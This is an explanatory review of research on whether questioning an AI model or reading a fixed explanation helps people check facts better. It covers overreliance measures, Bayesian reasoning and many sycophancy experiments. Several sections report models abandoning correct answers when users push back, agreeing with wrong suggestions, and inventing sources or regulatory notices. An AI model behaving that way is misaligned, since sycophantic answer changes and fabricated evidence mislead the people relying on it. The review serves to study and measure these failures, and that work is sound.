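# Questioning an AI model versus reading a fixed explanation when people check facts

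## The two kinds of help and how their effects are measured

People increasingly check facts with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can read a fixed explanation of why an answer is right, or they can question the model and ask it for evidence. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and AI safety have studied both kinds of help, mostly in separate experiments. Their work bears on which kind leaves people better able to tell true claims from false ones.

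Suppose two people want to know when a certain drug left the market. An AI system tells both of them 2011, but the real year was 2014. The first person also gets a paragraph that describes liver damage in patients and a review by a regulator. The paragraph may be well written but wrong, and he cannot get more information from it. The second person can type questions to the system instead. She asks which regulator withdrew the drug, then asks for the notice. The system may give her a notice with the correct date, or it may fluently describe a notice that does not exist.

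The *verifier* is the person who must decide whether a claim is true, and the *verdict* is the system's stated conclusion (true, false or undecided). A *static explanation* is a finished text or display that supports a verdict and stays the same whatever the verifier wants to know. In *interactive questioning*, the verifier's questions or requests for evidence determine what the system produces next. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes a similar distinction between explanations given to the reader once and those produced through an iterative process that takes the user's input.

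Few studies have compared the two directly. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 85 articles, counted 44 that used interactive interfaces and 42 that used fixed ones, with one article in both groups. The survey counted as interactive any prototype that lets people adjust or manipulate an explanation, not only those that let people question the AI. Much of the evidence therefore comes from comparing results across studies with different people, tasks and AI systems, so it supports only weak comparisons.

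### What a follow-up question is for

A verifier can use follow-up prompts for different purposes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT and offered them three kinds of sample prompts. These were requests for another kind of explanation ("Explain step by step"), requests for more information, such as sources, and challenges to the answer ("I think you are wrong. Try again").

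The first kind clarifies. It helps a verifier who did not follow the original answer, but explaining a false claim more clearly does not make it true. A request for evidence can bring in something that the verifier can check outside the conversation, like the regulator's notice. A challenge tests whether the system keeps to its answer, but the result is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues point to earlier research in which models often changed their answers when challenged, and a model can abandon a true answer as well as a false one. The value of any reply as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the reply is if the claim is true than if it is false. Challenges predate chatbots of this kind. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) describes formal dialogue schemes that let the user argue against a system's decision.

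Some research on "clarifying questions", such as *Is That Clear?* (2026), studies cases where the AI system questions the user instead, to learn their preferences before it answers.

It also matters which system the verifier questions. Kim and colleagues' participants questioned ChatGPT about its own answers, so a gap in its information that caused the first error could also cause errors in its replies. A second system may not have the same gap, although two models with similar training may well share mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate fact-checking model, trained at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to examine sentences from the responses of Gemini, Google's chatbot. The fact-checking model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and then gives a rating. Human raters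 read some or all of that output but could not converse with the model, so by the definitions above they had a static explanation from a second system.

### Four measures

*Accuracy*, the share of claims that the verifier judges correctly, is the most common measure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, and 16 of them reported accuracy. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong AI answer, and it is measured as the share of wrong AI answers that the verifier accepts. *Underreliance* means rejecting a correct AI answer.

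Accuracy can stay the same while overreliance changes a lot. Suppose two groups of verifiers use an AI system that is right on 80 of 100 claims. Each claim is either true or false, so a verifier who rejects a wrong AI answer has judged the claim correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (of 80) | 76 (95%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong AI answers accepted (of 20) | 16 (80%) | 8 (40%) |
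| Claims judged correctly (of 100) | 76 + 4 = 80 | 68 + 12 = 80 |

Both groups score 80%, as would someone who accepted every answer without reading it, but Group B's overreliance is half of Group A's. Let *p* be the share of claims on which the AI is right, *a* the share of right answers that people accept, and *b* the share of wrong answers that they accept. Accuracy is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). These two groups score the same only when *p* is 0.8. If the AI is right half the time, Group A scores 57.5% and Group B 72.5%. If it is right 95% of the time, Group A scores 91.25% and Group B 83.75%. An experimenter who sets the AI's error rate therefore also determines, perhaps unintentionally, which group scores higher.

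Splitting the results by whether the AI was right solves part of this problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did so for people who saw an AI model's two candidate answers to hard questions. Their accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher than that of unaided people where the model was right, and 5.3 points higher where it was wrong, though the smaller difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.213). The paper interprets this asymmetry as overreliance. Jain and colleagues use a stricter test, which counts help as causing overreliance only when people with it do worse than people without it on the items the AI got wrong. These results would not count as overreliance under that test, because accuracy on those items was no lower with help.

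Kim and colleagues ran a second, larger experiment, with 308 participants and questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. When the AI gave an answer with no explanation or sources, participants agreed with 67.2% of the correct answers and 78.2% of the wrong ones. Presumably many of them already believed the wrong answers. The simple measure counts all agreement with those answers as overreliance, including agreement the AI did not cause, so a comparison with unaided people is useful.

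In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a judgment alone, then saw the AI's advice, then had the chance to revise. Recording the initial judgment lets researchers count overreliance more narrowly. The traditional definition includes a person who starts wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, whereas a newer one, from 2023, includes only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, object that such methods fit conversation badly, because reliance builds up over many turns and there is no single moment of advice. They would track how the user's position changes from turn to turn. Reliance seems easier to measure in fact-checking than in most uses of a chatbot, since the verifier still ends with one judgment that an experimenter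 can score.

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. In Kim and colleagues' small study, ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of them the participant ended up agreeing with it, with an average confidence of 6.15 on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants who agreed with a correct first answer averaged 5.97, so they were no less confident when they were wrong. Participants then went over the same questions again with the follow-up prompts. They kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in only 8. Kim and colleagues stress that sixteen people are too few to settle anything. Going over a question a second time might also raise confidence, whatever prompts people use.

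*Discernment* is the ability to rate true claims as more credible than false ones. People rate the claims, not the AI's answers, so researchers can measure discernment before people use the system and again when they no longer have it. Becoming equally suspicious of all claims does not improve discernment. If a person's average rating drops from 70 to 55 for true claims and from 50 to 35 for false ones, she believes fewer falsehoods, but her discernment is unchanged because the gap is still 20 points.

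People's own reports cannot replace these measures. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Ng and Shwartz (2026) found that people who played a text game on sustainability thought they had learned less than essay readers thought they had, but scored higher on a quiz a day later. Trust cannot replace these measures either. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared aids for checking AI answers, people who got a model-written explanation trusted the answering system more but caught fewer of its errors.

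### Why raters matter

AI safety researchers have paid particular attention to verifiers who rate language models' answers as part of the models' training. This training makes a model more likely to produce answers of the kind the raters scored highly. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable ratings can reward answers that only look good. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which raters often preferred confident-sounding answers whether or not they were correct.

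The invented groups show how overreliance affects training labels. Each group mislabels 20 claims in 100, but Group A passes 16 false claims as true, while Group B passes 8 and wrongly rejects 12 true ones. A developer who trained a model on Group A's labels would reward twice as many false claims as one who used Group B's, and probably the ones with the most convincing defences.

Developers still have reason to give raters AI help. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, the AI model alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while unaided raters were right on 75.1%, or 80.6% when several raters voted on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Help that leads raters to adopt the model's verdict on these sentences loses that human advantage.

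### What a fair comparison holds constant

When interactive questioning works better or worse than a static explanation in an experiment, researchers can attribute the difference to the format only if they know the two groups were alike in five other respects.

- **Information.** A conversation can win simply by delivering more facts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems beat professional canvassers and champion debaters, and the advantage seems to have come from the quantity of information they supplied at speed. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI held to human speed and message length. Ng and Shwartz avoided the problem by giving their essay, chatbot and game the same arguments and facts. Strict equality has a cost, though, because the chance to get a fact that the fixed text left out may be the main benefit of asking. Giving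 both formats the same source material is a reasonable compromise.
- **Length.** Kim and colleagues capped their AI responses at 180 words, since ChatGPT's answers otherwise ran from 48 to 213. Jain and colleagues showed some raters two opposing AI arguments, with twice as much text as the next longest display. Accuracy did not improve, and they suspect that raters may have stopped reading.
- **Time.** In Kim and colleagues' larger experiment, participants who opened a source were right 60.1% of the time, against 49.2% for those who had sources and opened none, but they also spent 2.11 minutes on a question instead of 1.08. Effort responds to incentives too. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with maze puzzles and found less overreliance when an explanation made checking cheap compared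 with solving the maze, and when correct answers earned more money. Both groups therefore need the same pay, and the experimenter should at least report the minutes.
- **Verdict.** Jain and colleagues found overreliance when raters saw the model's verdict together with its reasoning or a confidence score, and none when they saw only search results and quotations. An experiment that sets an explanation with a verdict against a chatbot without one is partly a test of the verdict. In a conversation the verdict can also change halfway. Participants in Kim and colleagues' small study corrected 3 wrong answers on the second pass, and in 2 of those cases ChatGPT had itself switched to the right answer.
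- **The share of wrong AI answers.** Both groups should face the same one, for the reason the arithmetic above gives, and it should be known to the reader of the results. Kim and colleagues set theirs at 50%, far worse than current systems, to get equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A chatbot can also make fresh errors in its replies, so matching the first answers may not be enough.

This kind of control makes questioning harder to study. Kim and colleagues let participants in the larger experiment write a follow-up question but showed them no reply, because a live model would have made different mistakes with different people. They accept that the experiment therefore shows more about how people react to particular responses than about how they interact with a model. A test of real questioning has to let the replies vary, and researchers can then only limit the material the replies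 draw on and record what each person saw.

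## When an answer to a follow-up question is evidence

Questioning an AI model should help a verifier catch more false claims than reading its prepared explanation if false claims are harder to defend than true ones. This is the case with human witnesses. An honest witness can answer a new question from memory, while a liar has to invent details that fit everything he has said before, and eventually contradicts himself. But a language model can write a fluent defence of either a true or a false claim, so the assumption needs testing for models.

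### How far one answer should move the verifier

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a reply should change a belief. In its odds form, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 75% is odds of 3 to 1.

Suppose the verifier checking when a drug left the market is initially 75% sure of the year the system gave. She asks the system why the regulator acted, and it gives a satisfying explanation 95% of the time when the year is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. A satisfying explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06, which raises her odds from 3 to 3.17 and her belief to about 76%. If she instead asks for the regulator's notice and looks it up, and this satisfies her 95% of the time when the year is right but only 30% of the time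 when it is wrong, a satisfying result has a likelihood ratio of 3.17. Her odds rise to 9.5 and her belief to about 90%.

| | Asks for an explanation | Asks for the notice and checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying reply if the claim is true | 95% | 95% |
| Satisfying reply if the claim is false | 90% | 30% |
| Belief after a satisfying reply | 76% | 90% |
| Belief after an unsatisfying reply | 60% | 18% |

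As the bottom row shows, she should still think the claim more likely true than false after asking for an explanation, whatever she hears, so the question cannot change her verdict. If she accepted the claim after a satisfying explanation and rejected it otherwise, she would be right 73.75% of the time, slightly less often than if she had accepted everything. With the notice, the same policy would make her right 88.75% of the time.

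A reader becomes overconfident if she overestimates how much more likely a good explanation is for a true claim than for a false one. Suppose she starts with odds of 3 to 1 that a claim is true, then asks for three explanations and finds all of them satisfying. If the actual ratio is 1.06 and the replies are independent, her odds should be 3 × 1.06³, or about 3.6, a belief of 78%. If she thinks the ratio is 3, her odds become 3 × 3³ = 81, and she is 99% sure. Her arithmetic is correct, but about 22 in 100 of the claims that reach this point are false.

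Even 78% is probably too high. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each reply is independent of the earlier ones, both when the claim is true and when it is false. But a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. Once it has described a review in 2011, its next answer will usually fit that description whether or not the review took place, so the second and third explanations add less evidence than the first.

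### Questions that do prove something

In the 1980s computer scientists worked out conditions under which questioning can establish a claim that the questioner could not check alone. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a well-known example about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. In the example, the prover claims that two large graphs are *not* isomorphic, which is hard to check directly because there are so many possible relabellings.

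1. The verifier flips a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to name the graph she started from.
4. She compares his answer with the coin.

If the claim is true, the relabelled graph matches only one of the originals, and the prover can always work out which. If the claim is false, the two graphs are the same apart from their labels. A random relabelling of one then looks exactly like a random relabelling of the other, so the prover can only guess the coin toss and is right half the time. Each further round halves a cheating prover's chance of passing, to 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds and less than one in a million after 20.

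Each correct answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, because its probability is 100% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. The ratios multiply because the verifier flips a fresh coin each time. Three correct answers would raise a verifier's confidence from 75% to 96%. The verifier who gave three fluent explanations a likelihood ratio of 3 each reached 99%, so she gave each explanation more weight than a round of a mathematical protocol justifies.

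Someone questioning a chatbot usually lacks nearly everything that makes the protocol work. She does not know the right answer to her question, so she judges the reply by how good it sounds, whereas the protocol's verifier compares it with the coin. Her questions are also easy to anticipate ("why?", "are you sure?"), and the model's training text contains many replies to similar ones. Nobody has proved a limit on how often a model can give a satisfying reply in support of a false claim. The rounds are also not independent, for the reason given above.

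A chatbot's wrong answers are also harder to interpret. The prover in the protocol never fails when his claim is true, so a single wrong answer shows that the claim is false, but a chatbot can be right about a date and still invent the document it cites as proof.

A verifier can recover part of the protocol by mixing in questions whose answers she already knows. These questions only test the model's accuracy on the subject, and a model that is generally accurate may still have this date wrong.

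### What a change of answer shows

Researchers have often measured how models respond when a user doubts an answer. Most of this work is about *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. The measurements are also useful for calculating likelihood ratios if they include both the model's right and wrong answers.

Lee (2026) did this in *Room to Reconsider* with four small open models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then got the same objection whether it was right or wrong: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects. A token is a word or a piece of one.

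| Qwen3-8B, per 1,000 questions | Reply of up to 96 tokens | Reply of up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 702 | 705 |
| Right answers abandoned | 91 (13.0%) | 89 (12.6%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 65 (21.8%) | 127 (43.1%) |
| Share of these changes that ended on the right answer | 42% | 59% |

With room to reason, the model was far more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. A change should therefore lower the verifier's belief in the first answer from about 70% to 41% at most. The new answer may also be wrong, since at least two in five changes ended on a wrong one, so it is sensible to treat the question as open. If the model keeps its answer, her belief in that answer should rise to at least 79%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 or a little more. (These are bounds because the published rates omit switches from one wrong option to another.) With short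 replies, the model keeping its answer is hardly evidence at all, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

An apology is even weaker evidence than a changed answer. OLMo-2 7B, another model Lee tested, opened 80% of its long replies with a concession but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

Other experiments found much worse behaviour. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, an older model from the same family, which got 119 right. After a bare "I think that's wrong", it lost 71 of those right answers and corrected 12 of the 81 wrong ones, so a verifier who took the new answer would have lost a right answer far more often than gained one. When Tran asked the model to answer again without objecting, all 81 wrong answers stayed wrong and 114 of the 119 right ones stayed right, so standing by an answer was almost no evidence that it was correct. Opening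 a fresh chat also corrected none of the 81 errors. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for one Qwen model and one model from Meta's Llama series. Under pressure, they abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. Tran asked for brief answers, and Lee's results suggest that this hides some self-correction, but the models and tasks differ too, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from answer length.

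These are all small models, and results for commercial ones vary widely. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Six of the models also did an arithmetic task, tracking a counter through many rounds and saying whether it passed a threshold. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly redid the calculation when a user objected. The share of its replies with visible calculation rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six politely worded objections, and 85% to 94% of those replies reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, often gave a new answer with no working. After a user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, 98% of its replies without visible working changed the answer, and it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.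 On this task, a changed answer from Sonnet is good evidence and one from Haiku is worse than no evidence, a difference that would be hidden by measuring only how often models change their answers.

Written working can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. In one round, Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a derivation with a planted error. Under two kinds of objection, it was 29 and 41 percentage points less likely to drop the wrong answer than when it had only stated the wrong value. It still corrected the flawed derivation in 57% and 38% of replies and abandoned a sound one in 6% and 4%, so a change was about nine times as likely when the derivation was wrong. These results come from 21 problem settings, and in new settings a sound derivation did not clearly make the model less likely to abandon a correct answer.

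How much a model's answers shift under one kind of objection is a poor guide to how much they shift under another. On moral questions in the same study, GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite view and 4.7 points when the user mildly disputed the answer. Haiku 4.5 moved more when the user mildly disputed the answer (21.7 points) than when the user stated the opposite view (13.1 points).

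A model's steadiness when challenged is also easy to overrate. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct solution to a problem in statics, the study of forces on objects at rest, along with the student's claim that it was wrong. GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, confirmed the correct work 46.5% of the time, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so 98.5% of the time. Gemini's high score supplies only half of a likelihood ratio, because it doesn't measure how often the model also stands by wrong answers. A model that never changed its answer would score 100%, but its steadiness would be no evidence that the answer was right. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, tested seven assistants on both halves and found that an assistant's readiness to change its answer did not imply that it accepted correct suggestions and resisted wrong ones.

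### When the verifier argues back

Many verifiers express doubt and also suggest or argue for another answer. The model then reacts to that suggestion as well as to the question.

When Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a coherent argument for a wrong option in *Who Flips?*, the models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct MMLU answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. No user expressed disagreement in this experiment, so social pressure cannot explain the result. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user who insisted on a wrong answer also cut accuracy, by 32.9 points for Nvidia's Nemotron and 12.6 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss, even though the models had complete evidence for the right answer.

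When a person checking facts argues for an answer instead of just suggesting it, a model is more likely to switch to that answer, but the switch is weaker evidence that the answer is right. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) compared the two approaches on borderline questions where the model could see its own earlier answer. A bare note with the right answer corrected 23.3% of wrong answers, and a bare note with a wrong answer displaced 1.9% of right ones, a ratio of about 12. With a supporting argument, the figures were 71.4% and 20.5%, a ratio of 3.5. The ratio may be lower still in other settings. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that, on factual questions, nine models followed helpful nudges only 1.58 times as readily as harmful ones.

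Models can also fail to change an answer when they should. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes models that became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, and that kept the answer despite evidence against it.

### Confidence at the second turn

Asking a model how confident it is may not help a verifier much. The usual test of such a figure is the *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured this error before and after a user tried to talk the model out of its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the error rose from 6.4 to 26.4 points when they took confidence from the probabilities the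 model assigned to its own words, which users rarely see. When the model stated its confidence outright, the error rose from 22.0 points at the first turn to 41.7 at the second. Across three sets of questions, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose.

A model's confidence can rise even after an exchange that adds no information. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models guess a secret city from clues, and sometimes replaced a clue with an empty exchange, such as a question about whether the hint was valid and the answer "Yes". The probability Llama-3.1-8B gave that its guess was true rose from 73.6% to 85.4% after the empty exchange, and to 83.3% after a real clue in the same place. The larger Llama-3.1-70B did respond differently to the two when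 the question was whether the clues so far were *sufficient* to settle the answer. Its probability fell from 14.3% to 3.0% after an empty exchange and rose to 27.6% after a real clue.

The direction of the error also varies. In Tran's study, Qwen2.5-7B was underconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 0.28, although 59% of its answers were right. When the user supplied the correct answer, accuracy rose to 84.5% but stated confidence fell further. Other model families did not show this consistent fall. A stated "90% sure" after several rounds of questions is therefore hard to convert into a probability without data on that model in that kind of conversation.

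### Which questions separate true claims from false ones

A follow-up question tests a claim well when a good answer is easy to give only if the claim is true, and when the person checking can recognise a good answer without trusting the model. Requests for a quotation, a source or a checkable consequence come closest to meeting both conditions.

Suppose that a model can point to a genuine supporting passage for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If a reader who is 75% confident in a claim finds the passage in the original source, the likelihood ratio is 8 and her confidence should rise to 96%. If the model fails to produce a passage, her confidence should drop to 40%. She then has reason to doubt the claim but not to reject it, because models also fail to produce sources that exist. These figures hold only if she opens the source. A model can invent a reference for a false claim about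 as easily as for a true one, so a reference she hasn't opened is weak evidence. A real quotation can also mislead out of context, even in experiments where software confirms that the words appear in the text.

Outside text also helps the model when it contains the correct answer. Tran found that one retrieved sentence containing the correct answer fixed 67% to 76% of the answers that were still wrong after a second asking, depending on the model. Sentences without the answer fixed at most 12% by the main scoring method and could displace up to 70% of right answers. Pasting in a loosely related article may therefore do more harm than good.

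A checkable consequence is something that must be true if the claim is true and that the verifier can look up elsewhere. For example, if the drug left the market in 2011, pharmacies should have sold almost none of it in 2013. The verifier can ask the model what else should follow from its answer, then compare that prediction with the sales figures, which, like the secret coin, the model cannot influence.

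The wording of a request matters even when the verifier has nothing to look up. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) took questions in six African languages that seven open models had first answered correctly, then suggested a wrong option. When they presented it as a candidate, the models chose it 54.1% of the time, and an instruction to verify independently cut this to 26.8%. When they presented it as the correct answer, the models chose it 74.7% of the time, and the same instruction cut this only to 67.0%. A verifier who has a suspicion does better to ask for a check without mentioning it.

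Letting a model decline to answer may also help. When Tran told Qwen2.5-7B to abstain if it was not confident, it still answered 38% of the questions it had gotten right twice and 6% of those it had gotten wrong twice. It was about six times as likely to answer when it had been right, but it also declined most of the questions it had been getting right.

Requests for reassurance ("Are you sure?", "Is that really true?") are the least informative follow-up questions because a model can say "yes" as easily to a false claim as to a true one. When a model stands by its answer, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 at best, as with Qwen3-8B's longer replies, and close to 1 with other models or shorter replies. The verifier rarely knows which ratio applies, and a "yes" gives her nothing to look up. If she counts each "yes" as evidence anyway, she can become as sure as she likes by asking repeatedly.

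## What fixed explanations do to fact-checkers

Experiments with people who read static explanations show what interactive questioning has to beat.

### Explanations against search results

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia with the aim of fooling other people. Five groups of 16 saw different things:

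- the claim alone;
- the claim and ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked out;
- the claim and a ChatGPT paragraph that gave a verdict with reasons;
- the claim and two ChatGPT paragraphs, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false;
- the claim, the ten Wikipedia paragraphs and the single ChatGPT explanation.

ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs that the search groups read. The comparison therefore controls fairly well for information, though the search group saw no verdict.

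Overall, people who read ChatGPT's explanation were right on 74% of claims and took 1.01 minutes per claim. People who read the Wikipedia paragraphs were right on 73% and took 2.53 minutes, and people with no help were right on 59%. But ChatGPT's verdict was correct on only 78% of the claims, and the results differed greatly between the claims it got right and the claims it got wrong.

| Claims judged correctly | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
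|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read the single explanation accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. Unaided people gave the same wrong answers 51% of the time, so the explanation did harm even by Jain and colleagues' stricter test. The groups were small and individual scores varied widely, so the exact size of the harm is uncertain.

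Readers who accepted a wrong explanation most often said that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia text, or that they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones rarely struck them as odd. All the groups with help were also overconfident in their wrong judgments, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

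If people's success rates stayed as they are in the table, the explanation would help them more than the Wikipedia paragraphs whenever the model's verdicts were right more than about 70% of the time. At 95%, explanation readers would score about 84% and paragraph readers about 78%. Current models are far more accurate than GPT-3.5, so this seems to favour the explanation.

Readers may not keep those success rates with a better model. Si and colleagues examined how people had recognized wrong explanations, and the most common reason (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim, for example, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then gave details that supported it, saying he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A stronger model presumably contradicts itself less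 often, so its remaining errors would be harder to notice.

Giving people the evidence paragraphs as well as the explanation did not solve the problem. People who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the paragraphs, and they relied on them in 63.5% of the cases where they correctly rejected a wrong verdict. But when the verdict was wrong, they still did worse than people who had only the paragraphs (43% against 54%). When the explanation was right, they did no better than people who had only the explanation.

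### Arguments for both answers

The two opposing paragraphs are a *contrastive explanation*, a format that other researchers have shown people before a chat. It gives no verdict, so readers can't simply adopt one. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. Contrastive explanations would produce higher overall accuracy than single explanations only if the model's verdicts were right less than 60% of the time. They were no better than the Wikipedia paragraphs.

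Showing people one paragraph for a claim and one against it fails when ChatGPT can argue well for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, with 2,326. The supporting paragraph repeated the third-place ranking, and the opposing one correctly ranked him fifth. Both sounded authoritative, and nothing on the screen showed which was right. In 41.8% of cases, people said they had gone with the side that seemed stronger. In another 26.9%, they noticed that both paragraphs led to the same answer, sometimes because ChatGPT had not argued its assigned side.

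The reader might have settled the Torre case by asking a follow-up question for the list of career wins and looking at it. Si and colleagues list as a limitation that their explanations were static and the same for every participant, and they suggest tailoring the evidence to different users.

### When the evidence is on the same screen

A newer experiment found no increase in overreliance from explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B supplied a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty. All participants could open the two documents behind each verdict in the same window. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of what made the model more or less certain. A control group read one sentence restating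 the verdict and percentage. The researchers chose the claims so that the model was wrong on half of them.

| Used the model's verdict | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and percentage only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by one of the study's authors, reports a separate test of the right-hand column, which found that differences that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307). However, each person saw only four wrong verdicts, and the researchers chose the sample size to detect medium effects, so the study could have missed a small harm.

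The most important difference from the 2023 experiment is probably the answers participants could give. Si and colleagues asked for true or false, so a reader who rejected ChatGPT's verdict had to commit to the opposite one. Warren and colleagues offered a choice between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so participants in doubt didn't have to commit to a verdict. The fall from 65% to about 36% is not evidence that people's judgment improved.

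The control groups also differed, since everyone in the 2026 experiment saw a verdict, whereas the people who read Wikipedia paragraphs in 2023 did not. The 2026 experiment therefore measured what an explanation adds once people know the verdict and can read the evidence, which seems to be very little. Some of the harm in 2023 may have come from the verdict rather than the explanation.

Warren and colleagues think the style of the explanations is a more likely reason. The explanations in their study pointed to particular passages and described how each one supported the verdict or affected the certainty, which may have made mismatches easier to notice. Some participants reported catching errors this way. But no group read an ordinary summary for comparison, and in the 2023 study, quotations from the evidence helped make wrong explanations convincing.

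The researchers originally planned to ask whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. The first three people to try this concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the system's verdict and explanation, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Three people are too few to prove much, but their behaviour suggests that fact-checkers with good evidence may have little use for an explanation.

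Explanations reduced how much evidence people read. In the control group, 83% of participants opened every document for every claim, compared with 57% of those who read explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who read explanations of the uncertainty. Reading less did no measurable harm in this study, perhaps because one document was often enough to judge a claim.

Participants also responded to cues that carried little information. They used the model's verdict 62.6% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when it was lower. The researchers had arranged for the model to be right on half the claims in each category, so in this experiment higher stated certainty did not make a verdict more likely to be right. The two categories contained different claims, which may account for some of the gap. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants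 treated statistics as a sign of quality instead.

### Explanations, sources and the wish to ask more

Ordinary chatbots usually offer evidence as links, which readers have to leave the conversation to follow. The larger experiment by Kim and colleagues tested explanations and links separately. Participants answered eight yes-or-no questions, each with a prepared response from an invented AI system called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once.

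| Theta's response | Agreed, answer right | Agreed, answer wrong | Would ask a follow-up, answer right | Would ask a follow-up, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

Participants agreed with answers more often when the response included an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources led them to agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. Participants agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones only when the response included sources.

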